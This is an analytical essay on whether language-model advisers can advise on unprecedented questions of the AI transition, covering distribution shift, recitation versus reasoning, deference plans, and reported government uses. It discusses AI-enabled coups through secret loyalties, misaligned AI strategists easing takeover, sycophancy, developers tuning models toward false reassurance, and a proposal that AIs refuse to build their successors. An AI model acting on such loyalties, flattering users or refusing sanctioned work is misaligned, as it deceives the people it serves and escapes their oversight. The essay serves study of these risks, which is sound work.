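# AI advice on unprecedented questions in the transition to advanced AI

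## What makes a question unprecedented for an AI adviser?

An AI adviser is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that someone asks to recommend or assess a decision. The person still makes the decision and carries it out. Letting AI systems make decisions that people cannot check in time goes further, and is called deference. Governments and armies have begun to use AI advisers, and some of the decisions they face concern AI itself. Language models have been trained on a great deal of writing about what advanced AI might do to research, work and political power, but none of it records how these changes turned out, because they have not happened.

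A minister who oversees a national AI project might ask an AI adviser whether to slow it down. The project's models now do most of its research, and each new model arrives sooner than the last. A general might ask how to guard against a coup in which the plotters use AI systems to do what earlier plotters needed soldiers for.

Both people are invented, but real leaders have done similar things. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close" and that he wanted AI to inform how he makes decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to President Trump about press reports that he had asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president,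 Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would likely celebrate, and US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that there is no evidence the chatbot determined the operation.

The minister is worried about an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing the research that improves AI. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* describes how progress might accelerate once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates the effect as a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in quick succession.

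The general's worry is an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group seizes power using AI systems in place of the people whose cooperation a coup used to need. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could remove the need for their cooperation. A head of state could fill the army with AI systems that obey only him, a company's chief executive could build secret loyalties into systems that others later deploy, or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan and arm a takeover. Both worries concern the transition, the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to outperforming people at most of it.

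### How a model comes by its answers

To make a language model, a developer first gathers an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Given the start of a passage, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the numbers to make the token that did come next slightly more probable, and repeats this across the whole body of text. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking a model who first walked on the Moon. They say the model produces "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common completion in its training text.

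A network at this stage does little more than continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant with particular habits and values. Developers train it on examples of good answers, and they have people or other models score its attempts so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. They also give it mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answers.

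A model writes its reply to a question token by token, and many models write out intermediate steps first. Some also search the web before replying, which adds new text to the model's input but doesn't change its trained weights.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, so a model without search has no information about last week's election. The training distribution is the range of text and tasks a model learned from, with their relative frequencies. It includes a great deal about football and tax law, and less about the politics of small islands. A question is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training distribution in a way that matters for getting the answer right. A question about an ordinary tax rule may be perfectly answerable even if it is written in a rare dialect. The general's request reads like many other security memos,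 but what makes it hard appears nowhere in the training text.

### Three kinds of novelty

Some questions are new only because they involve a new fact. For example, a minister may ask which committee must approve emergency spending under a law that parliament passed after the model's knowledge cutoff. This question is not unprecedented in an interesting sense, because models have been trained on many questions of this form. The adviser can get the text of the law from search or a pasted document, though it can still misread it.

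Other questions combine familiar parts in a new way. The one Trump reportedly put to Grok is probably an example. No one had captured the president in question before, but foreign troops have captured other rulers, such as Manuel Noriega of Panama, and unpopular governments have fallen many times while reporters watched the streets. An adviser has to put the parts together, but each part has known outcomes from past cases.

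The hardest questions are those where the relationship between causes and outcomes has changed. Suppose the general's staff describe a plot involving four officers, with no public support and with unions ready to call a general strike. Such plots have usually failed, largely because they need thousands of other people to go along with them. If machines under the four officers' command do the soldiers' and workers' jobs, the strike may achieve nothing, and a plot that fits the same description may succeed.

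Machine learning has a notation for the difference between a new combination and a changed rule. Let x be the situation and y the outcome. P(x) is how often each kind of situation occurs. P(y | x), "the probability of y given x", is the rule, such as how often a coup succeeds when the plotters hold the capital and most of the army stays in barracks. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, uses a spam filter to explain how either can change. If customers start to receive longer emails from other time zones, but the features that indicate spam stay the same, only P(x) has changed. If spammers adopt a new strategy, so that features which used to indicate an honest message no longer do, P(y | x) has changed.

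When only P(x), the mix of cases, shifts, past outcomes remain good evidence. An analyst who knows the new mix can correct for it without any new outcomes, by giving some past cases more weight. In an invented record of 100 past coup attempts, 90 took place in poor states, where 30 succeeded, and 10 in rich states, where 1 succeeded. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases (the reference class), is 31% over the whole record. Suppose that half of future attempts will take place in rich states. The analyst weights each past case by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the share of its kind in the future and q(x) is its share in the record. The weight is 0.5/0.9 for poor states and 0.5/0.1 for rich ones. The corrected estimate is half of 33% plus half of 10%, or about 22%.

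A shift in P(y | x) breaks the method. If loyal machines have replaced the conscripts in rich states, the 1 in 10 figure describes a world that no longer exists. A longer record of the same kind would make matters worse, because the adviser would be more confident in the wrong number. The new situations may also show no sign of the change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case, in which every animal formerly called a cat is now a dog and vice versa. The pictures look exactly as before, so no program could detect the change from them alone. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a shift in P(y | x) the hardest kind for any system that infers from examples, and concludes that coping with it takes a further phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples, which in the general's case would be coups.

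Whether a case counts as a new situation or a change in the rule depends partly on what the staff include in x. If x includes "the army consists of robots under one command", the case becomes a new situation under the same laws of politics as before. Reweighting the old record still fails if that kind of situation had no chance of appearing in it. Where q(x) is zero, the weight p(x)/q(x) is infinite. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) adds that for situations outside the old data, the old P(y | x) is not uniquely defined, so the usual measure of how far the rule has moved can take any value. The paper's solution is to pair new situations with old ones, mostly near neighbours, and compare their outcomes, which still requires outcomes from the new situations.

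These results limit a learner that has only past cases to go on. A learner can also use assumptions, and Dive into Deep Learning states that reliable learning is impossible without some assumption about how the old data relate to the new. An adviser that answers the general's question correctly will have relied on one, such as the assumption that a force able to stop every other force decides who governs, whatever that force is made of. How much historical evidence remains useful under such assumptions is a separate question.

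A shift in P(x) alone can still hurt a model's performance, because the model may fail to apply a rule in unfamiliar cases even though the rule still holds. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested this on a game whose rules never change. It compared 500 positions that masters have reached at least a thousand times, 500 that came from ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces placed at random on the board. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest thinking setting, proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the intermediate ones and 51.6% of the scattered ones. Moderate reasoning cut the average loss per move of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the scattered positions by about 65%, but it still lost roughly the value of a bishop per move there, against about a tenth of a pawn in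 familiar positions. Scattered positions may also be inherently harder, which could account for some of the difference in move quality. That explains less of the difference in illegal moves, because the pieces move by the same rules in every position. These models are no longer the newest, so the rise in errors as positions become less familiar matters more than the exact figures.

### Plentiful opinion, absent outcomes

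Most writing about bridges or fevers is also opinion, but people have had a chance to correct it in light of events. When a bridge falls, an inquiry explains why, the textbooks change, and later writers repeat the corrected version. A model that learns to predict such text also learns the corrections.

Text about the transition has had no such correction. People have written a great deal about AI and its future in surveys, essays, forums and news, often carefully, and this published discourse contains ready answers to the general's question. Forethought alone makes ten recommendations, six to AI developers and four to governments. For example, it recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A model could repeat these recommendations in a well-organized answer, and they may well be right.

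The same report notes that control of a fraction of the armed forces might be enough for a coup, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Having several suppliers therefore has two opposing effects, because a corrupted supplier controls less of the army but there are more suppliers to corrupt. Which effect is larger depends on whether one supplier's machines would act against another's, and no one has ever seen this happen.

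Training does not close this gap. Text prediction rewards the answer that a writer would have given. Human raters can judge whether a plan is clear and plausible, and software can check a proof or a program, but neither can check whether a plan would prevent a kind of coup that has never occurred. Search only finds more of what people have already written. As a result, a model can be most fluent on questions where its answers have never been corrected.

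Floridi and colleagues argue more broadly that language models generate hypotheses but do not test them against reality unless some other system does it for them. This looks too strong for models in general, since developers now train them against automatic checks in mathematics and code, but it seems about right for the transition, where no such checks exist. Their example of a model trained only on astrology, which would give astrologically plausible answers, fits the case well. The literature on AI risk is far better argued than astrology, and some of it draws on real coups and economic history, but that difference does not affect the training process. Goldhaber hopes that trusted AI advisers could help humanity avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, but one of his reasons for doubt is that it may be too hard to validate whether their advice is wise.

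### Recitation and reasoning

If outcomes can't show whether the advice was good, how the model arrived at it matters a good deal. A model recites when it gives an answer because that answer, or one like it, is common in its training text. It reasons when its answer depends on the facts of the case, so that changing the relevant facts would change the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) states the contrast in practical terms. A small edit that alters a question's meaning should change a reasoned answer but not a memorized one, while rewording alone should not change a reasoned answer but may change a memorized one. Suppose the minister's adviser recommends a slowdown when the nearest rival is two years behind, and uses the same words when the rival is two weeks behind. The advice could be right both times, but if it never mentions the rival,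 recitation is the more likely explanation.

Recitation here includes more than word-for-word copying. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) limits "memorization" to near-exact reproduction and uses "comprehension" for answers that come from learned associations and survive a paraphrase. It reserves "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps, where each step and the stopping point depend on what came before. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand it can answer the next one from learned associations. The general's question may likewise require less reasoning than its difficulty suggests, because essays and forums have discussed it many times.

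*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested the models of its day on eleven familiar tasks with altered rules, and they did substantially and consistently worse than under the usual rules. Models have improved greatly since then, but according to *MemoReason* (2026), it is still an open question how far their results come from abstract reasoning, pattern matching or remembered facts.

A single answer can combine recall and reasoning. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) trained models on logic puzzles and found that they memorized many of them, but also reasoned better about them as they memorized more. Reasoning can also help recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that letting a model write out its thinking improves its answers even to simple factual questions, mostly because recalling related facts first makes the right one easier to retrieve. Written reasoning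 is therefore weak evidence that a model worked out its answer rather than recalled it.

Good advice to the general would probably also mix recall with reasoning. The adviser might recall that armies should buy from several suppliers, then notice that only one supplier in this country can build the control software, and propose that a court and the legislature each hold a key to it. The adviser would be reciting the recommendation about suppliers. The proposal to divide the keys may come from reasoning or from another essay in the training text, and the answer would look the same either way.

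## Which plans for the transition rely on AI advice, and how good must it be?

Some plans for getting through the transition safely assume that AI systems will give good strategic advice. Ben Goldhaber hopes that AI advisers would warn people about a dangerous intelligence explosion. Wei Dai, who writes on AI strategy and philosophy, hopes that AI systems would also help bring about a pause in the development of more capable AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers full deference, in which AIs make the strategic decisions themselves. Deference requires the best judgment from AIs, because people have time to question a warning but may not have time to stop a decision that an AI is already carrying out.

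### Warning, persuading and deciding

Goldhaber assumes that people have AI advisers they trust and consult, and that the advisers deserve this trust because they have "good epistemics", which roughly means that they use reliable methods to find out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves. Goldhaber also assumes that they have "shared epistemics", a common foundation that lets different advisers and people trust one another's reasoning. Goldhaber concludes that such advisers would recommend avoiding an intelligence explosion if and only if it is a danger, and that humanity could coordinate around their advice.

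An AI adviser's warning is evidence of danger only if the adviser is more likely to give it when the danger is real. Suppose a minister thinks an intelligence explosion is as likely to be safe as dangerous. If the adviser would warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, a warning should raise the minister's estimate of danger from 50% to 90%. If it would warn 90% of the time either way, perhaps because such warnings are common in its training text, the estimate should stay at 50%. In general, a warning multiplies the odds of danger by P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger), which is 1 for the second adviser. The people who first wrote such warnings may have had good arguments, but the minister could read those arguments directly.

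Goldhaber keeps the premise about shared epistemics because real advisers won't be perfectly rational, so they might not agree without it. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem covers an ideal case where agreement is guaranteed. If two perfectly rational people start with the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the estimates must be equal.

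Goldhaber sketches two ways in which coordination could come about. In one, everyone has a trustworthy AI adviser. The advisers point out that most people stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and that others with similar advisers will be reaching the same conclusion. Once people know that this view is widely shared, a supermajority turns against the race. In the other, every government listens to AI advisers. Governments currently have reason to sabotage each other's AI projects to stop anyone from gaining a decisive advantage. Good advisers would explain this situation to all of them and recommend hardware and institutions for verifying an agreement. Goldhaber doesn't promise that wise advisers would favor a halt, and he says that building them to favor one would destroy the trust that the plan depends on.

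Dai's proposal, from February 2026, gives the AIs a more active part. It assumes aligned AI systems near human level, meaning ones that pursue the goals their developers intend. If they become good enough at strategy, they may realize that neither they nor people are yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy for AI to keep improving itself safely. They might then persuade or help people to bring about a pause. Dai calls this an alternative "victory condition", and Goldhaber's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the passage with approval. The essay also cites David Manheim's observation that an AI which builds a better AI is building its own replacement, so it might have its own reasons to object. Manheim wants AIs to refuse such work. Dai would rather have people deliberately make AIs better strategists, and have the AIs argue their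 case and work with people instead of refusing on their own.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes deference as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle outside dangers such as rival projects, and make the strategic decisions. The case for it is that people who insist on checking everything will fall further and further behind. A developer in a hurry may have no better option, although the essay calls the risks huge and buying more time far preferable. In a halfway arrangement, AIs take over the other work while people keep making the strategic choices until later AIs are ready to make them. During that period AIs still advise on strategy, and their advice has to be good enough that people choose well with its help.

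### Judgment without feedback

Dai had earlier hoped to raise AIs' philosophical competence, so that aligned AIs could help people align the next generation of AIs and guide them through the rest of the transition. Dai now thinks this may be too hard, and proposes strategic competence as a more reachable target. Roughly, strategy is about which actions will achieve a goal, such as getting two rival states to accept inspections, while philosophy is about questions whose terms are unclear, such as how much risk people alive today should accept for the sake of later generations.

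It is hard to train AI in high-level strategy or philosophy because reality gives little or no feedback, so developers have to rely on human judges. Dai suggests that strategy may still be significantly easier, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and because high-level strategy is continuous with lower-level kinds that are easier to train. For example, a model can play thousands of simulated negotiations, or run a simulated company, and get a score each time.

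The second reason holds only if skill carries over from the levels with feedback to the level without it. It may, but commanders who win battles don't always choose the right wars. A single decision can also involve both kinds of question. In one of Redwood Research's examples, an AI lobbies a government to reduce the risk from AI and must decide how much persuasion is acceptable when a rival AI is using far more of it. A purely strategic adviser could predict which arguments would work but couldn't judge whether it should use them.

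A commenter on Goldhaber's later essay points out that AIs need far more training data than people do to learn the same thing. Developers can make up for this in games, mathematics and programming, where data or feedback is plentiful, but not in philosophy or long-term strategy. Good judgment in those fields might therefore require models that learn from as few examples as people do, and such models would be much more capable in general. Redwood Research has the same worry, because an AI that learned as efficiently as a top expert could train on far more experience than fits in a human life and might quickly become superhuman. Redwood guesses that safe deference doesn't require this kind of learning, but is unsure. If the guess is wrong, good advice about the transition may come only from systems so powerful that it arrives too late to be of much use.

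Commercial pressure probably won't solve the problem either. Redwood Research expects companies to succeed in making models follow instructions on short tasks that are easy to check, because customers pay for that. It expects problems to remain in long, messy work where no one can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, such as answering the minister's question.

### Would the level of top experts be enough?

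Redwood Research suggests that a reasonable target is AIs with capabilities and judgment competitive with top human experts in AI safety and in "generally making the situation go well". The AIs would need to think of important considerations, make strategic decisions under great uncertainty, do alignment research and handle philosophical questions. They would also have to stay at this level while thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies worked for months at perhaps fifty times human speed. That could be a decade or two of work per copy, long enough for a group of AIs to drift from its purpose or become an echo chamber.

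The essay concedes that no one really knows what level is good enough. It suggests that human level might be, because the first AIs only have to be good enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned without causing a catastrophe along the way. It calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference", by analogy with a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere inside it. The essay puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks, given a good start, at perhaps more than 90%, even with a lead of only about a month over outside dangers.

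That figure is a guess, and the bowl may not have the right shape. To improve its successor's judgment, an AI must be able to recognize better judgment. If it underestimates a danger that has never occurred, it may prefer a successor that makes the same mistake, and nothing would correct either of them until the danger arrived. The essay acknowledges part of this problem when it says the AIs may not know how much effort to put into improving their own judgment.

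A more familiar objection is that top experts on AI risk reach opposite conclusions even after years of study, so most of them must be wrong about something important, and an AI that matched them would be too. Redwood Research mostly rejects this. It names four well-known figures in AI safety who disagree a great deal, Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, and says that judgment comparable to any of theirs would probably be good enough. In its view, mistakes of this kind would slow the work, perhaps by a factor of five, but would not usually be fatal. It also expects that experiments will settle many of the disputes, and that AI labor will be plentiful enough to pursue several strategies at once and combine several ways of weighing evidence. It adds that human researchers would face the same disagreements if they did the work themselves.

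These replies work well for research. If experts disagree about which alignment method is most promising, a large workforce can try them all. They work less well for the minister's decision, because a country can't both slow its AI project down and speed it up, and trying one course may rule out the other. The minister can combine several experts' views into a compromise, but a yes-or-no question with a deadline still requires a yes or a no. The comparison with human researchers shows only that deference may be no worse than having people do the same work in the same time. It isn't an argument against taking longer, which the essay itself would prefer.

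Redwood Research also hopes to do better than the experts by training AIs to be well calibrated, so that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and by testing different ways of reasoning on comparable problems. It concedes that problems similar enough to the real ones may be hard to find.

### Why knowing may not be enough

Many people already think a race to superhuman AI is a bad idea, but they have not been able to stop it. Perhaps they lack a way to act together, and an AI adviser won't give them one by telling them what they already know.

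How much advice can help depends on what each side stands to gain. In an invented example, two AI projects must each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the racer gets 3. A project that thinks its rival will pause with probability p expects 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it should pause if p is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all take part. Advisers could help a great deal in this case, because each project needs only enough confidence that the other will pause.

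If the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, each project does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so being more confident that the rival will pause doesn't make pausing the better choice. The projects need an agreement that changes the payoffs, with inspections and penalties.

Whether the real projects face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous an intelligence explosion would be, which is the question the advisers are supposed to answer. If it would probably harm whoever starts it, the payoff from racing alone is low, and a warning that both sides believe could turn what looked like a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Goldhaber worries that a stag hunt will instead become a prisoner's dilemma if different models assess the risk differently, because some groups will follow cautious advisers while others race ahead. He hopes that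 outside systems such as structured debate and new scientific institutions could bring the advisers' views together.

Coordination doesn't require the advisers to reason. If every government's adviser recited the same warning, each government could predict what the others were hearing, and that might be enough for a pause. But shared advice would unite governments just as effectively around a false alarm or false reassurance, so Goldhaber still needs the premise about good epistemics.

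Defenders of Dai's plan could also reply that capable AIs would eventually have much more influence than today's worried experts. These AIs could make the case to millions of people at once and help design the agreement. But their influence may arrive late. While developers can still retrain a model that objects, its objections may achieve little. Once developers can't retrain it, people are relying on its goodwill.

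### Misaligned strategists and reassuring ones

Better strategic skill would also help a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Dai acknowledges that the plan could backfire by making a takeover easier. The proposal is therefore meant for people who are fairly confident that near-human AIs will be aligned, but who worry about aligning much smarter ones or about other problems of the transition. Another possible reply is that strategic skill will probably improve anyway as models become more capable. Deliberate work on it would then mainly change the timing, making the work less dangerous but also less valuable.

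An adviser that can only answer questions is safer than one that can act. Some of the government advisers Goldhaber imagines are simple tools for analyzing intelligence, so this restriction protects his plan more than Dai's, which needs AIs that can persuade people. A persuasive misaligned AI could do harm through advice alone. Redwood Research assumes that other work has already ruled out AIs that secretly plot against people. It would also defer only to AIs that accept correction and shutdown, and it would use none more capable than top human experts because it expects smarter ones to be harder to align.

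Developers may also interfere with the advice. A company that sells AI has a reason to use post-training to make its models express less worry about AI, and Goldhaber lists this among the main ways his plan could fail. Outsiders could find the change hard to detect, because false reassurance about an intelligence explosion might not become apparent until one happened. Goldhaber expects many groups to advertise their AI as truthful, but is not sure buyers could tell which claims were true.

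He has no complete answer to this, but he proposes testing whether models show the habits of a good reasoner and building a shared body of knowledge for them to reason from. Both would help only if someone other than the developer had a say in them. Safety-minded developers could cause the same problem. If one trained its model to warn about AI, the warnings would be worthless as evidence, even if they were true. Dai's plan depends on improving a model's strategic thinking without deciding in advance what it should conclude. With no outcomes to compare its conclusions against, it may be difficult to separate improving the model's thinking from choosing its conclusions.

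### How leaders use AI advice now

Official and press accounts of governments using language models mostly concern office work, intelligence and targeting. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reports that 1.5 million Pentagon workers are on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Major General Taylor, a commander in South Korea, wants AI to inform his own decisions. He told DefenseScoop that his army regularly uses AI for predictive analysis of its supplies. He was most excited about using it in intelligence work to "help us predict things".

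President Trump's reported session with Grok in December 2025 is the clearest case of a head of state asking a model about a strategic decision. According to a letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats, who are his political opponents and rely on press reports, Trump spent hours talking to the chatbot at a meeting with Elon Musk. Grok had called Maduro deeply unpopular, and after Venezuelan exiles in the United States celebrated Maduro's capture, Trump reportedly thought Grok was "ingenious". The celebrations were weak evidence for that opinion, because Maduro's unpopularity was already well known and the exiles' reaction doesn't show how people in Venezuela felt. A leader who comes to trust a model after an easy question may also trust it on questions without precedent.

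In another case the model was wrong. During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and it began planning a response (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The Democrats' letter says that the military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The officials could catch this mistake because, unlike advice on preventing an AI-enabled coup, it concerned a real cargo that someone could check.

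The letter also partly blames overreliance on AI for a US missile strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children. The evidence for that is mixed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not communicate with each other. The military did use AI to select targets on a large scale in that war, but choosing targets is a different task from advising whether to fight. Some senior officers have urged caution as the administration pushes for more military AI, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

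Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may give leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Goldhaber similarly fears sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He wants an adviser to act more like a doctor, who serves a patient's health even when the patient would prefer a different answer. This would be hard for a chatbot when a president already favors an operation and asks whether people will welcome it, especially if the chatbot's owner is in the room.

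According to The Korea Times, the Democrats asked the White House to preserve the president's questions and the chatbots' answers, and an unnamed official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires. Without the full exchanges, no one can tell whether a model's advice challenged or repeated a leader's assumptions, or compare that advice with what happened afterwards.

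## Can a system trained on the past advise on what has no past?

Better records of AI advice would help only if models can give good strategic advice. Some scholars of business strategy argue that they can't, because a system that learns from past text can only look backward. Their examples are aircraft, phones and physics, but the argument would apply even more to a minister or general facing something that has never happened.

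### The case that models only look backward

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything people had written by then. It would call Galileo's claim that the Earth goes around the Sun delusional because, even if its training text included Copernicus, far more astronomical texts would put the Earth at the center. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer whose writings on the subject were popular. On this view, a model can judge whether a claim is true only by how often people have made it.

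Felin and Holweg contrast this with the way people learned to fly. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. In 1903, after the scientist Samuel Langley tried and failed, the New York Times estimated that powered flight would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers succeeded nine weeks after Langley's failure. An adviser who matched belief to the available evidence would have told them to give up. But they had a causal theory that divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They used it to choose experiments, which produced the missing evidence. Felin and Holweg think new knowledge depends on beliefs that go beyond the data, and that language models can't form such beliefs.

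McBride (2026) gives a mechanical reason in *Mean Articulation Machines*. A model assigns most of the probability to common continuations, and the software usually picks the next token from among the most probable, so models seldom produce rare ideas. McBride cites tests in which older models could decode a message when every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a common code, but failed when the shift was 2 or 8 places. McBride argues that if someone in 2006 had asked a model for an innovative phone, it would have suggested a better BlackBerry, with a keyboard and a removable battery. The iPhone went against several of the industry's firm beliefs at once. A user could tell the model to reject accepted ideas, but would have to know which ones. McBride concludes that language models of the current design "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs".

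Some evidence comes from investing. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate, Felin describes a study of venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools. These investors put more of their money into startups that resembled past successes, and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, very large successes. The tools were mostly predictive software rather than chatbots, but they had learned from past cases in a similar way.

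The argument from frequency is weaker than it looks because the probability of a token depends on everything before it, including the steps the model has just written. A large number may appear nowhere in the training text and still be by far the most probable continuation of a correct calculation. Similarly, an unpopular conclusion can be the most likely ending to an argument that leads to it. Post-training on problems with checkable answers strengthens this tendency because it rewards the right answer even when a wrong one is more common. How a model trained only on old text responds to new ideas has to be tested, and researchers have begun to build such models.

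The flight example also benefits from hindsight, and Felin and Holweg admit that they picked it opportunistically. Many other beliefs that went beyond the evidence turned out to be wrong. The Wrights could test theirs by building aircraft and seeing whether they flew. Neither the minister nor the general has such an easy test, and a human adviser with a bold theory would have the same problem.

### AI strategists that stop learning

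Even an adviser that learns from results can get stuck. Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, prove this in a mathematical model of a market where every firm lets its own AI choose its strategy. Each AI has a list of possible business models, which may number in the trillions, and a set of theories about what each would lead to. In every period, it picks the business model with the highest forecast profit over some number of future periods. It then observes the result, but never what the other options would have brought, and updates its confidence in each theory by Bayes' rule.

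The assumptions favor the AIs. Their data are accurate, they update without error, and at least one theory on each list correctly describes what the firm will observe. Neshenko and Ryall show that the market will almost surely reach a state in which each AI's forecasts about the strategies in use are nearly perfect and each AI's choice is the best one according to its own forecasts. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Forecasts about untried strategies can remain badly wrong, because no observation contradicts them.

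In their worked example, two firms sell the same product. The market price is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 10 to make. A firm can make 22.5, 30 or 45 units. Each firm's AI initially expects a profit of 837 from making 22.5 units, 778 from 30 and 534 from 45, so both choose 22.5. The price is then 55 and each firm earns about 1,013, ignoring some random noise that the example adds. If one firm had switched to 30 units, the price would have been 47.5 and that firm would have earned 1,125. Neither AI finds this out. Over time, each AI's forecast for 22.5 units becomes more accurate, while its forecast for 30 units stays at 778.

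In this case the trap hurts customers but benefits both firms, since each would earn only 900 if both switched to 30 units. Neshenko and Ryall add that a human manager can restart the learning by adding a strategy that was not on the AI's list, but may have little reason to. The search costs money, the firm loses some profit while the AIs relearn, and rivals may copy the improvement or start a price war. A firm with higher current profits has more to lose.

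Suppose a government speeds up its own AI project whenever a rival advances. Its AI adviser could become excellent at forecasting what happens next, but because the government never pauses, the adviser's estimate of what a pause would do would not improve after training. A minister who checked the adviser's record would correctly find almost no errors, but the record would contain no evidence about how well the adviser predicts the effects of a pause, the option the minister most needs to understand.

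Neshenko and Ryall's result doesn't show that people would do better. They note that purely human organizations fall into the same trap, and they assume without proof that people can sense when their list of options is incomplete and that current AI can't. The trap also depends on the AIs choosing only what already looks best. An adviser could recommend trying another option just to learn from it. This is easy when the trial is a month of higher output, but much harder when it is a pause in an international race.

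### New cases from known mechanisms

Felipe Csaszar replies in the published debate that people, too, learn only from past experience. Another participant, Karim Lakhani, says that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research and failure. On this view, an adviser can advise on an unprecedented case if it knows the mechanisms involved and can work out their combined effect, as an engineer does when designing a bridge for a site where no one has built before.

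Felin answers that recombination doesn't explain the hard part, which is choosing which combinations to try. The number of possible combinations is astronomical, and nearly all of them are useless. He thinks people use a theory to pick out the few worth trying, and that models have only past associations to go on.

Two mathematical results severely tested this disagreement in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been unproved since 1859. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had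 been open since the late 1970s. It concerns whether certain easily defined quantities take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute.

No one had written these proofs before, so no model could have recited them, and McBride was wrong to say "never" about science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also supports Lakhani's view of where new things come from. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Combining familiar parts can produce something that no one could have found by looking for the most common opinion. Alpöge guided Claude over months of work, though, so some of the judgment about which combinations to try was human.

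These results are trustworthy because they have been checked. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day, confirming that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that several independent checking programs accept it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein is also writing a human-readable guide with the help of AI models, but its second draft still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that the hypothesis is true before they understand why.

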